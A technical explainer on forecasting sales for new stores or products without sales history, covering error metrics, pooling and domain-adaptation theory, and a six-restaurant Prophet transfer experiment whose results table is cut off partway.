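# Forecasting sales for a new store or product with no sales history, using models trained on other series

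## The problem of a sales series with no past

Sales forecasting means estimating how much a shop will sell, or how many units of a product customers will buy, over a coming period. Most methods estimate the trend and the weekly and yearly patterns in the shop's or product's past sales, then extend them forward. A shop that has not opened or a product that has just gone on sale has no such record, which forecasters call the cold-start problem. One way to handle this is to train a model on the sales of other shops or products and apply it, unchanged, to the new one.

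A restaurant chain that opens a branch next month has no sales data for that branch, but the manager has to draw up a staff rota and order food before the first customer arrives. Both depend on how much the branch will sell each day. If the manager orders too much, food spoils, and *How to Learn from Others* (Hirt, Kühl and colleagues, 2020), an experiment with six restaurant branches, names spoiled food as a main cost driver for restaurants. The chain does have years of daily sales from its other branches, and it knows the new branch's opening date, the public holidays and the menu prices.

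### Targets, sources, level and shape

The target series is the one the planner wants to forecast, and the source series are those with past sales on which a model can train. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches, from a day for a rota to a year for a budget. A covariate is any input other than past sales. Some covariates are fixed, such as a product's category or a store's city. Others vary from day to day. Some of these, such as holidays and planned promotions, are known in advance, while others, such as the weather, are known only as they happen.

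Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *TMAML*, write the difference that a missing past makes as two equations. For a series with a history, a model *f* forecasts the sales *y* at *h* steps ahead from

$$\hat y_{t+h} = f(y_{\text{past}},\; z_{\text{past}},\; x_{\text{past and future}},\; s), \qquad h = 1,\dots,H$$

where *z* stands for inputs that become known only as they happen, *x* for inputs known in advance and *s* for fixed attributes. Before the first sale the terms with a past drop out, which leaves

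$$\hat y_{t+h} = f(x_{\text{future}},\; s).$$

Janssens and colleagues call this zero-window forecasting; a plainer name is a zero-history forecast. Under the second equation, two branches that open on the same day with the same recorded attributes get the same forecast, however different their streets are. Whatever sets a new store apart can affect its forecast only if it is included in *x* or *s*.

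A sales series can be split into a level and a shape. The level is the series' average size, such as mean daily sales. The shape is the pattern relative to that level, such as busy Saturdays, a summer peak or the response to a promotion. In the simplest version, sales on a given day equal the level multiplied by a shape factor for that day. Suppose an established branch sells 400 meals a day on average and 600 on Saturdays, which gives a Saturday factor of 1.5. A new branch with the same factor but a level of only 150 would sell 225 meals on Saturdays. A model carried over unchanged from the old branch would forecast 600, which is useless for ordering food even though the Saturday factor is right.

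Gaps of this kind can be far larger. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *RAID*, found two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker with nearly identical product descriptions and a 112-fold difference in weekly volume. Using the faster seller's sales as a forecast for the slower one would overstate them by that factor. Their method therefore handles the level and the pattern of sales separately. It subtracts each similar product's mean from its sales, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the resulting patterns. It then scales this average using a mean and a standard deviation estimated from the new item's description. The level is still just as hard to estimate, but the difficulty is confined to those two numbers.

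### Three kinds of new series

A retailer's sales can be arranged in a table with a row for every product and a column for every store, where each cell holds one sales series. A new store is an empty column. An existing product entering another store is a single empty cell in a row and a column that both hold data. A product that nobody has sold before is an empty row.

When a chain opens a new store, it has the complete records of its other branches, including the history of every product it plans to sell. It also knows the new store's planned address, floor area, prices and opening hours, but it has no observations of how customers at this address behave. The restaurant branch is an example of this case, and the total the chain needs to forecast is the sum of the empty column.

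When a store starts selling an existing product, the product's sales elsewhere show how it responds to seasons and prices, and the store's sales of other products show how much trade the store does. *Hyper-local sustainable assortment planning* (2020), which presents a method for deciding what each store should stock, fills the gaps in a table of sales by product and store using matrix factorisation. This technique finds a few hidden factors behind the rows and columns and combines them to estimate the missing values. By itself, it cannot fill a row or column that is completely empty, such as that of a product with no sales in any store. A product can also be new to a whole country. *ZODIAC*, by Yakushin, Beathanabhotla and colleagues, forecasts demand for items entering new marketplaces, using signals from both the source and the target market.

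For a product that has never been sold anywhere, the planner has only its attributes and the sales of other products. The assortment method just described falls back on the product's pictures and text. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, lists older substitutes for a sales history: surveys that ask customers how likely they are to buy, and growth curves, which describe a typical launch by a few parameters, such as the saturation level and the point where growth begins to slow. The forecaster can estimate those parameters from similar products. Because a new product's sales partly follow the pattern of a launch, the forecaster has to align older products by weeks since release as well as by calendar date, and an established product's latest year of sales may be a poor guide.

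Waiting for sales data often doesn't solve the problem. *An Exponential Factorization Machine with Percentage Error Minimization to Retail Sales Forecasting* (2020) describes a multinational footwear retailer in Singapore whose new items have lead times of up to six months and life cycles as short as eleven weeks. The retailer uses the forecast to decide how many of each item to buy. A second order placed on the day an item goes on sale could arrive after the shops have stopped selling it.

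### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero shot" has two meanings in research on this subject. Hirt and colleagues use it for forecasting a branch with no available sales history, such as a new or planned one. The term has a weaker sense in work on pretrained forecasting models, which are trained once on large collections of unrelated series. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, define it as forecasting without re-estimating the model's parameters for the target, with the target's observed history still used as input. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same definition, with a historical context of fixed length. In *Pets*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2025) use "zero-shot transfer" to mean training on one dataset and testing on another without further training,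 and the model again receives a window of the test series' past.

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish a true cold start, where the length of the history window, *L*, is 0, from the published zero-shot results of pretrained models, where *L* > 0. The table lists what each kind of method can use.

| Method | Target history in training | Target history as input | Target covariates | Other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
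| Model fitted to the target alone | Yes | Yes | Optional | No |
| Pretrained model, "zero-shot" | No | Yes | Some models | Yes, in pretraining |
| Transferred model with adaptation (further training on the target) | Yes, often a short stretch | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Zero-history forecast | No | No | Yes, if known in advance | Yes |

The covariates column matters because fixed attributes are much of what a planner knows before a launch, and most pretrained models cannot accept them. Of five such models compared in *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026), a study of new solar installations, only TabPFN-TS accepts fixed attributes. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 accept covariates that change over time, and Moirai 2.0 and TiRex accept none. A model can use other series when forecasting as well as in pretraining, but a user may turn this off. In *FARE*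 (2026), a retail forecasting method, Chronos-2 runs with its cross-series learning disabled, so each forecast depends only on the series' own history and known factors. This setup would have very little to work with for a new store or product, which has no history.

### How to measure the error

Hewamalage et al., in a survey of forecast evaluation, list more than thirty error measures. Three of them cover most of what a reader needs here. Write *y* for actual sales, *ŷ* for the forecast and *n* for the number of periods in the test. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) takes each day's error as a share of that day's sales and averages the shares. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up all the errors and divides by all the sales:

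$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t} \qquad\qquad \text{WAPE} = 100\%\times\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}y_t}$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, compares the forecast's average error with the average error of a naive forecast over the *T* periods of training history:

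$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{s=m+1}^{T}|y_s-y_{s-m}|}$$

The naive forecast repeats yesterday's value when *m* = 1 and the value from the same day last week when *m* = 7. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, specifies *m* = 7 for weekly patterns. A score below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than the naive forecast's average error on the training data.

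Here is a made-up example. A new branch sells 50 meals on Monday, 100 on Friday and 250 on Saturday.

| Forecast | Monday | Friday | Saturday | MAPE | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable attempt | 100 | 100 | 200 | 40% | 25% |
| Zero every day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Half of actual sales | 25 | 50 | 125 | 50% | 50% |
| Double actual sales | 100 | 200 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten times actual sales | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 900% | 900% |

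The reasonable attempt misses by 50 meals on Monday and by 50 on Saturday. MAPE counts the Monday miss five times as heavily because Monday is a quiet day, while WAPE weights the two equally. MASE also requires the typical difference in sales from one week to the next. If that difference were 40 meals at this branch, the score would be 33.3 / 40, or about 0.83. But a branch that has just opened has no earlier weeks from which to calculate it, so researchers can compute MASE for such a branch only in experiments where they have a sales history that they withheld from the model.

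The other rows show that forecasting too high can score much worse than forecasting too low. A forecast of zero scores a MAPE of exactly 100%, and since sales forecasts do not go below zero, forecasting too low can never score worse, while the error from forecasting too high has no limit. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) described this as a disadvantage of MAPE in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. WAPE has the same ceiling when every forecast is too low, as the table shows. So a reported error of several hundred percent always means that the model forecast far too much, at least on some days, and that forecasting zero would have scored better.

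The asymmetry matters most when the level is unknown, as it usually is before an opening. Suppose a chain opens two branches, and one will sell 100 meals a day and the other 400, but nobody knows which. Forecasting 100 for both gives a MAPE of 37.5%. Forecasting the true average, 250, gives 94%, and forecasting 400 gives 150%. A planner therefore gets the best MAPE by forecasting the lower figure for every branch. WAPE is 60% in all three cases. This difference between metrics can change which method ranks first in a comparison. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study, a forecast that repeats last season's values ranks first by MAPE on one type of series, whereas AutoARIMA, a classical statistical model, ranks first by MASE on every series length from 48 observations upwards.

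MAPE is also undefined when actual sales are zero, because it divides by them. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026), which uses daily data from Walmart, replaces it with WAPE for that reason. The problem is worse for launches. Yakushin and colleagues report that about 30% of the launches they studied had zero outcomes. WAPE still works as long as the evaluation pools many products, but the pooled figure gives more weight to large sellers and differs from an average of each product's own WAPE.

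None of these measures shows the direction of an error. Direction matters for a transferred model because, if the model has the wrong sales level, its forecasts will be consistently too high or too low. The signed mean of forecast minus actual shows this bias.

### Yardsticks and usable baselines

An error figure means little without something to compare it with. The standard comparison in sales forecasting is the seasonal naive baseline, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. Hirt and colleagues use the yearly version, so the baseline forecast for 3 February 2017 is the actual figure for 3 February 2016. This is a somewhat weak baseline for a restaurant because it matches different days of the week, in this case a Friday with a Wednesday.

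A branch that opens next month has no sales figure for the same date last year, so forecasters cannot use that figure as a baseline. Researchers can compute the baseline only because they test on established stores and hide those stores' past sales from the transferred model. The baseline therefore uses data that would not exist for a real new store. A zero-history forecast that beats it is remarkably good, but even one that falls short may be the best anyone could have made at the time.

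Of the baselines a planner could really have used, the most common is probably the average sales of comparables, which are existing products or stores chosen for their similarity to the new one. *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail* (2020) gives the example of a merchandiser who forecasts sales of a sleeveless top with a botanical print by averaging the sales of similar tops from last season. According to the same paper, buyers, distribution staff and store managers at the fashion chain Zara picked comparables from the current season, which was possible because new products arrived every two weeks. Janssens and colleagues use a cruder baseline that pools the sales values of all their training series and forecasts the same quantiles, those of the pool, for every day of the horizon.

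A planner can also rescale the sales history of one comparable store or product. If the nearest branch has 80 seats and sells 400 meals a day, the planner can forecast 250 meals a day for a new branch with 50 seats and assume the same weekday pattern. This method transfers the shape of the series and guesses the level separately, without machine learning. A complicated model that forecasts no better is of little use to the chain.

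The third usable baseline is a manager's estimate. Janssens and colleagues describe expert judgement and rules of thumb as the traditional way to produce cold-start forecasts, and a manager may know things that no covariate records, such as roadworks outside the store. Judgement is also the hardest baseline to test. A researcher can hide an old store's history and compute an average of comparable stores years later, but a manager's estimate is only fair if it was made before the store opened, when nobody knew what its sales would be.

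## What theory says can be carried over from other series

Adding random noise to the earlier split into level and shape gives a simple model of a store's sales on day *t*:

$$y_t = L\, s_t\, e_t$$

Here *L* is the level, *s* is the shape factor for the day and *e* is the noise. The shape factors and the noise each average 1, so *L* is the mean daily sales. Existing branches are often a good guide to *s*, because a chain's branches share a calendar, a menu and usually a weekly rhythm. They are a much weaker guide to *L*.

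### A perfect shape at the wrong level

Suppose a new branch has exactly the same shape as an established one, but the established branch sells *r* times as much. A model trained on the established branch forecasts *rLs* for a day on which, leaving noise aside, the new branch sells *Ls*. The percentage error is

$$\frac{|L s_t - r L s_t|}{L s_t} = |r-1|$$

The shape factor cancels, so the percentage error is the same on every day of the forecast. MAPE and WAPE both equal |*r* − 1|, which gives the scores in the earlier table of made-up forecasts: 100% for *r* = 2, 50% for *r* = 0.5 and 900% for *r* = 10. When the forecast is too high (*r* above 1), the expected percentage error with noise included is still at least *r* − 1.

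Swapping the source and the target replaces *r* with 1/*r*, so the error depends on the direction of transfer. If one branch sells 400 meals a day and another sells 100, transferring from the large branch to the small one gives an error of 300%, while transferring the other way gives 75%, even though the branches are equally similar in both directions. Differences in sales levels may therefore explain some of the asymmetry in the table of errors between restaurant branches in the experiment by Hirt and colleagues.

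A very large error is weak evidence that the shape failed to transfer. A forecast with a perfect weekday pattern still has an error of 300% if it predicts four times actual sales. To test the shape by itself, a researcher has to rescale the forecast to the target's true level and measure the remaining error.

### The error that an unknown level leaves

A planner who knew *r* could divide the forecast by it and remove the problem. Before the opening the planner knows only how levels vary among comparable stores. Assume that these levels are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*. The new store's level is then the median level multiplied by exp(*σZ*), where *Z* is a standard normal variable. If the planner forecasts the median, the percentage error is |1 − exp(−*σZ*)|, and averaging over *Z* gives

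$$\text{expected error} = e^{\sigma^2/2}\,\bigl(2\Phi(\sigma)-1\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the error from the level alone, with a perfect shape and no noise.

MAPE penalises high forecasts more than low ones, so the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is exp(−*σ*²) times the median, rather than the median itself. Its expected error is 2Φ(*σ*) − 1, and no forecast based only on this distribution of levels can do better.

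| *σ* | About two-thirds of stores are within this factor of the median | Expected error, forecasting the median | Lowest possible expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 43% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 113% | 68% |

At *σ* = 0.5, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 22% below the median. A chain that used this forecast to order food would order too little for 69% of its new branches, so the lower MAPE has little practical benefit.

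Daily noise and mistakes in the shape add to this error. If they are also lognormal and independent of the level, the variances of the logarithms add up. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 for the level and 0.2 for everything else. The combined *σ* is then √(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.54, and the expected error is 47%. In this example, knowing the level would reduce the error to 16%, whereas a perfect shape with no noise would reduce it only to 43%.

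Adding source stores reduces the forecast error only up to a point. Estimating the median from *K* stores adds *σ*²/*K* to the variance. With *σ* = 0.5, the expected error is 48% when the chain has six stores and 43% when it has an unlimited number. The remaining 43% comes from real differences between stores, which more data from existing stores cannot remove.

Attributes that predict a new store's sales level can reduce the forecast error. A large floor holds more customers, a busy street brings more of them past the door, and a higher price usually means fewer units sold. The planner can regress the logarithm of each existing store's level on its floor area, footfall and prices, then use the fitted equation to predict the new store's level. The error then depends on how far stores typically fall from that prediction. If the log levels have standard deviation *σ* across stores and the attributes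 explain a share *R*² of their variance, the standard deviation around the prediction is *σ*√(1 − *R*²). With *σ* = 0.5, attributes that explain half of the variance reduce the expected error from 43% to 29%. To reduce it to 16%, they must explain 84% of the variance, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.2.

A small chain will struggle to reach that. With six branches and three attributes, the regression estimates four coefficients from six points. It will probably fit those six branches closely but predict sales at a seventh badly.

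### Why one model for many series can beat separate models

The usual argument for training on other series is that each series alone is too short. A model fitted separately to each store or product can capture what is peculiar to that store or product, but it also fits the noise. A global model, a single model trained on all the series, has far more data for each coefficient.

A global model need not treat different series alike. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that for any collection of separate models there is a global model that gives identical forecasts. This is possible because a forecasting model is a function that takes a series' past and returns a forecast of its future, so a single function can return different forecasts for two series if their pasts differ.

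They then compare how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. Let there be *K* independent series, each worth *N* independent observations, with errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Separate methods choose from a set of candidate functions *H*ᵢ for each series, and the global method chooses once from a set *J*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gaps are below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|H_i| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \quad\text{(separate)} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log|J| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \quad\text{(global)}$$

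The sum in the first expression grows with every series added, while log|*J*| stays fixed. With 100 series worth 100 observations each and *δ* = 0.05, choosing among 1,000 candidate functions for each series gives a bound of 0.19. A global method choosing among a million gives 0.03. A global model can therefore be much more complicated than any of the separate models and still be less prone to overfitting. These are worst-case bounds on the average error across the set, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. For a series considered on its own, the worst case is better with its own model.

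Montero-Manso and Hyndman's equivalence result does not extend to a store with no sales. They consider forecasts for series already in the set, and their proof relies on those series having different pasts. They point out that the equivalence fails for regression in general, where two cases can have identical inputs but different outcomes. A zero-history forecast is this kind of regression because its only inputs are attributes and calendar dates.

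Pooling data can improve decisions even across unrelated series, provided each has some data of its own. *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) simulates 10,000 unrelated stocking decisions, each with 20 data points on demand. Pooling the data closed over 80% of the gap between solving each problem separately and making the best decisions possible with full information. It did so by making the noisy estimates more stable. A new store has no sales data to estimate from, so its forecast has to come from the other series, and their similarity to the store matters.

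*Data Aggregation and Demand Prediction* (Cohen, Zhang and Jiao, 2022) gives a method for deciding which parts of a demand model a retailer should pool across items. The model predicts sales, or the logarithm of sales, from features such as price, promotion, season and colour. Each feature's coefficient may be common to a whole department, common to a cluster of items or specific to one item. For example, all ice creams might share a seasonal pattern, while promotions affect groups of items in similar ways. The algorithm fits a model to each item separately, tests whether the coefficients differ between items, groups similar ones and re-estimates the model with the shared coefficients pooled.

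If a linear model has enough data and the algorithm groups its coefficients correctly, each coefficient adds roughly *v*/*m* to the squared forecast error, where *v* is the noise variance and *m* is the number of observations that share the coefficient. For an item with 20 weeks of sales, ten coefficients fitted to that item alone add 10*v*/20 = 0.5*v*. If eight of them are instead shared across a department with 2,000 observations, those eight add 0.004*v* and the two specific to the item add 0.1*v*, for a total of 0.104*v*. Cohen and colleagues prove that items with the least data gain the most from pooling.

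The same arithmetic shows that as an item's own record shrinks towards nothing, the eight shared coefficients remain accurate, but the error in the two item-specific ones grows without limit. An item's sales level is an item-specific coefficient unless its attributes predict it. The algorithm also cannot be used on an item with no sales, because it starts by fitting a model to each item.

The largest field result on pooling in these sources comes from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. In *Pooling and Boosting for Demand Prediction in Retail*, Lei, Qi and colleagues (2025) use the sales of a whole category to improve forecasts for individual products. Category totals are steadier than product sales because fluctuations in different products' sales partly cancel out. The category data serve as regularisation, a constraint that stops the product model from following its own noisy data too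 closely. They derive the method's error for linear models and show that pooling reduces it. For large-scale use, they build the same idea into gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

On more than 6,000 weekly observations from 2020 and 2021, the method forecast over 9% better than JD.com's benchmark. JD.com conservatively estimated savings of 0.01 to 0.29 renminbi in operating costs per unit sold. The method also did well on Walmart data. Lei and colleagues add that using category sales directly may not help, so the gain depends on how the model combines product and category data. Their method fits a model to product sales, so the 9% is evidence about improving a forecast that already uses product data. It doesn't measure how accurate a forecast from category data alone would be.

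### From the group average to the store's own sales

Hierarchical estimation, or partial pooling, connects the forecast made before an opening to those made after it. It starts from the average of the comparable stores and gives more weight to the new store's own sales as they arrive. Let *μ* be the mean of the comparable stores' log levels and *σ* their standard deviation, as before. After *n* days, divide each day's sales by its shape factor, take logarithms and call their average *x̄*. If these daily values vary independently around the store's true log level with standard deviation *τ*, the best estimate is

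$$\log \hat L = w\,\bar x + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \tau^2/\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the store's own average towards the group's. Suppose comparable branches have a median of 250 meals a day, with *σ* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.3, and the new branch's adjusted sales average 150 from the first day.

| Days of sales | Weight on own sales | Estimated meals a day | Expected error from the level |
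|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 172 | 21% |
| 7 | 0.95 | 154 | 9% |
| 14 | 0.97 | 152 | 6% |

A single day of trading halves the expected error, a larger reduction than attributes explaining half of the variance could achieve. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because a wet week or an opening offer affects several days at once, so seven days of sales provide less information than seven independent observations. The first weeks may also not be typical of later sales.

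The store's own sales receive half of the weight when *n* equals *τ*²/*σ*². This takes less than a day for the restaurant but can take much longer for a slow-selling product. If weekly sales vary with *τ* = 0.9 and comparable products differ by *σ* = 0.3, it takes nine weeks, and some of the shoes sold by the Singapore footwear retailer have a life cycle of eleven weeks.

Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, derive a similar rule for models of which product a customer chooses. The weight on the estimate pooled from the other stores is roughly

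$$\frac{d/n}{d/n + \Delta^2}$$

where *d* is the number of coefficients, *n* is now the number of customer choices observed at the store, and Δ is the distance between the store's true coefficients and those of the pooled model. With seven coefficients and 50 customers, *d*/*n* is 0.14. A store at a distance of 0.3 from the rest of the chain would put about 61% of the weight on the pooled estimate, and a store at a distance of 1 about 12%. The formula holds only up to constant factors, so these figures are rough.

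The theorem does not justify relying entirely on the chain for a new store, even though the weight approaches 1 as *n* approaches zero. It requires a minimum number of local observations per coefficient, and Δ is usually estimated as the gap between the store's own fitted coefficients and the pooled ones. A store that has not opened has no fitted coefficients. Bekci and colleagues also split the pooled model's error into sampling error, which falls as the other stores supply more data, and mismatch with the particular store, which stays the same.

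They tested the method on several hundred stores of a European clothing retailer. Each model ranked products by predicted revenue, and the score was the share of actual revenue that the top-ranked products brought in. Partial pooling beat the stores' own models by an average of 2.6 percentage points and full pooling by 3.1 points. Full pooling is the only one of the three that a store with no sales could use. It came last, but only half a point behind the stores' own models, which is fairly encouraging for the transfer of product rankings. Rankings do not depend on a store's overall sales level, so the test did not measure whether a planner could have forecast how much each store would sell.

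### What can be proved before the first sale

Domain adaptation theory studies models trained on one population, the source domain, and used on another, the target domain. Its best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any model *h* in a class of models *H*, the target error is at most the source error, plus a term for how different the inputs are, plus the combined error of the best single model for both domains:

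$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\bigr]$$

A planner can estimate the first term by testing the model on source sales withheld from training. To estimate the second term, the divergence, the planner needs only input data from both stores, such as dates, prices and attributes, and trains a classifier to tell which store each row came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is close to zero. When the planner works from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. Nobody can measure the joint error *λ* without target sales, because it includes the error on the target.

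Ben-David and colleagues prove the bound for yes-or-no classification. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes how Mansour and colleagues extended it to other measures of error that are bounded and symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Absolute error in meals qualifies if sales have an upper limit. Percentage error does not qualify because it is not symmetric. Forecasting 200 meals when the actual number is 100 is a 100% error, while forecasting 100 when the actual number is 200 is a 50% error.

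Suppose one restaurant branch, the source, sells an average of 400 meals a day and another, the target, sells 150. Their sales have the same shape and no noise, and the model's only input is the calendar. The model fits the source perfectly, so the first term of the bound is zero. The divergence is also zero because both branches have the same calendar. Any single model's errors at the two branches must add up to at least the difference between their sales, which averages 250 meals a day, so *λ* is 250. The transferred model's actual error is also 250. The planner could have measured the first two terms in advance, but the whole error is in *λ*, which can't be calculated without target sales.

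Adding attributes does not solve this problem. If the inputs include floor area and no existing branch is the same size as the new one, a classifier that can split on floor area separates the new branch from the others perfectly, and the divergence reaches its maximum. In the classification version of the bound, half of that maximum is 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound holds for every model and cannot help a planner choose one. Leaving out floor area makes the divergence small again but moves the difference between the branches back into *λ*. According to the survey, making the source and target inputs more alike may also not be enough when no model does well on both. Measures of similarity can still help a planner choose between sources, but they cannot guarantee that the forecast will be accurate.

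*PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) notes that adapting without target outcomes can be impossible even under strong assumptions. Sales forecasting has a simple version of this problem. Suppose everything a planner knows is consistent with both a low level of sales and a level *r* times as high. Any forecast based on that information will have a percentage error of at least (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) in one of the two cases. For levels of 150 and 400, the smallest possible worst-case error is about 45%, which the planner achieves by forecasting 218.

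Ben-David and colleagues' theory also covers how to combine source data with target sales once some exist. The survey gives the weighting that minimises their bound. With no target observations, all the weight goes on the source. Once there are about *V*/*A*² target observations, where *V* measures the flexibility of the model class and *A* is the divergence plus *λ*, the source should get no weight because using it makes the forecast worse. With *V* = 10, this happens at 1,000 observations if *A* is 0.1 and at about 111 if *A* is 0.3. The planner does not know this threshold before opening day, because *A* includes *λ*.

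Anything more definite needs an assumption about how the new store relates to the old ones. The natural choice is that the new store is a random draw from the same population. The chain can then estimate *σ* from its existing branches. It can also hide one branch's history, forecast it from the others and treat the error as a sample of the error to expect for the new store. The chance that the new store's level falls between the lowest and the highest of *K* existing levels is (*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1), whatever the distribution. That is 71% for a chain with six branches, and reaching 95% takes 39. Companies do not choose sites at random, though. If a chain took the best locations first, its next branch will tend to sell less than these calculations predict.

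## A store-to-store experiment with six restaurants

Hirt and colleagues took six established restaurants, hid each one's sales history in turn, and forecast its sales with a model trained on another of the six. Their data end in December 2017. They published the study in 2020, in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on business informatics, before the large pretrained forecasting models appeared.

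### The branches and the wish to share models

The six restaurants belong to two chains, α and β, which serve different types of food. Branches 1, 2 and 3 are in chain α, and branches 4, 5 and 6 are in chain β. Branches 1, 2 and 4 share a city, and the other three are each in a different city. The records begin in 2012 for branch 1, in 2014 for branch 3 and in 2013 for the rest. Hirt and colleagues summed the receipts into daily net sales, counted sales after midnight towards the previous business day, and removed tips and obvious recording errors.

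The weekly patterns differ between the chains. Branch 1 sells most on Fridays and Saturdays and little on Sundays, while branch 4 sells well on Fridays and Sundays but less on Saturdays. Hirt, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) studied what appear to be the same six branches in a companion paper, *Sequential Transfer Machine Learning in Networks*. They report that branch 5 seems to close on Sundays and that the owners, who are separate legal entities, would not share their raw data.

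Because of that reluctance, Hirt and colleagues wanted one restaurant to train a model on its own records and share only the finished model, rather than pool all the sales records in one place, as a global model normally requires. They imagine digital markets in which companies trade such models. Each transfer in the study therefore has only one source branch.

### How the model turns a date into a forecast

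The model is Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool that Taylor and Letham developed at Facebook and described in *Forecasting at Scale* (2017). Hirt and colleagues chose it after preliminary tests of several methods, including classical ARIMA models and a neural network. They wanted an interpretable model that performed well and did not look for the best possible one.

Prophet models sales as a function of the date, so a trained model needs only a date to make a forecast. This makes it easy to use for a branch with no sales history. Many other forecasting models can't run for such a branch because they calculate tomorrow's sales from those of the past few days or weeks. Hirt and colleagues gave Prophet no other inputs, such as weather or local events, so a given source model makes the same forecast for every target branch.

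The first step is to take the logarithm of daily sales, to base 2. The model then describes the logarithm as a sum of a trend, a weekly pattern and a yearly pattern:

$$\log_2 \hat y(t) = g(t) + s_{\text{week}}(t) + s_{\text{year}}(t)$$

The trend *g* is a line made of straight pieces that join at dates called changepoints. With a starting slope *k*, an offset *m* and a change of slope *δⱼ* at each changepoint *cⱼ*, it is

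$$g(t) = \Bigl(k + \sum_{c_j \le t}\delta_j\Bigr)\,t + \Bigl(m - \sum_{c_j \le t} c_j\,\delta_j\Bigr)$$

The second sum shifts each new piece of the line up or down so that it starts where the last one ended. Prophet allows many possible changepoints, but its fitting procedure favours values of *δⱼ* close to zero, so the slope changes noticeably at only a few of them. After the last day of training data, the trend continues at its final slope.

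Each seasonal pattern is a Fourier series, a sum of waves that repeat after a fixed period *P*:

$$s(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(a_n\cos\frac{2\pi n t}{P} + b_n\sin\frac{2\pi n t}{P}\Bigr)$$

Taylor and Letham found that *N* = 3 for the week and *N* = 10 for the year work well for most problems. Three pairs of weekly waves can reproduce any pattern across the seven days of the week around an average. The shortest of the ten yearly waves lasts about five weeks, so the yearly part can follow a summer peak but not the effect of a single public holiday.

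The last step reverses the logarithm by raising 2 to the power of the sum. The branch in the earlier example sells 400 meals a day on average and 50% more on Saturdays. Its trend is 8.64, because 2 to the power of 8.64 is about 400, and its weekly pattern adds 0.59 on a Saturday. The sum is 9.23, and 2 to the power of 9.23 is about 600 meals. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the seasonal terms act as shape factors that multiply the level.

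The seasonal terms have no constant of their own, so the trend sets the whole level. For a branch that sells 150 meals a day, the trend should be 7.23 instead of 8.64. If the two branches have the same shape and growth, that gap of about 1.4 in the offset *m* is the transferred model's only error, and it makes every forecast 2.7 times too high.

### Four ways to train

Hirt and colleagues compared four ways of training, all tested on daily sales in 2017.

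| Method | Training data | Further training on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, one year | Target branch, 2016 | None |
| Own model, all years | Target branch, up to 2016 | None |
| Transfer unchanged | Source branch, up to 2016 | None |
| Transfer with adaptation | Source branch, up to 2015 | 2016 |

Only the third is a zero-history forecast. The yardstick is the seasonal naive baseline, and the paper reports MAPE alone.

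Models trained on all of a branch's own data beat the baseline at every branch, with an average error of 20.4% against 29.8%. Models trained on only one year of that data averaged 34.1% and beat the baseline at three branches. These one-year models are weak competitors for a transferred model, because Prophet can hardly separate a yearly pattern from a trend or a one-off good month using a single year of data. Taylor and Letham saw it overfit the yearly pattern slightly in their own one-year example.

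### Errors when the model moves unchanged

These are all the 2017 errors when a source model is applied unchanged to another branch, given as MAPE in per cent.

| Target | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | From 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 (α) | – | 41.0 | 49.7 | 84.3 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
| Branch 2 (α) | 101.9 | – | 16.8 | 67.3 | 88.0 | 79.1 |
| Branch 3 (α) | 108.9 | 31.2 | – | 65.9 | 87.4 | 78.0 |
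| Branch 4 (β) | 465.6 | 246.2 | 202.7 | – | 64.3 | 43.3 |
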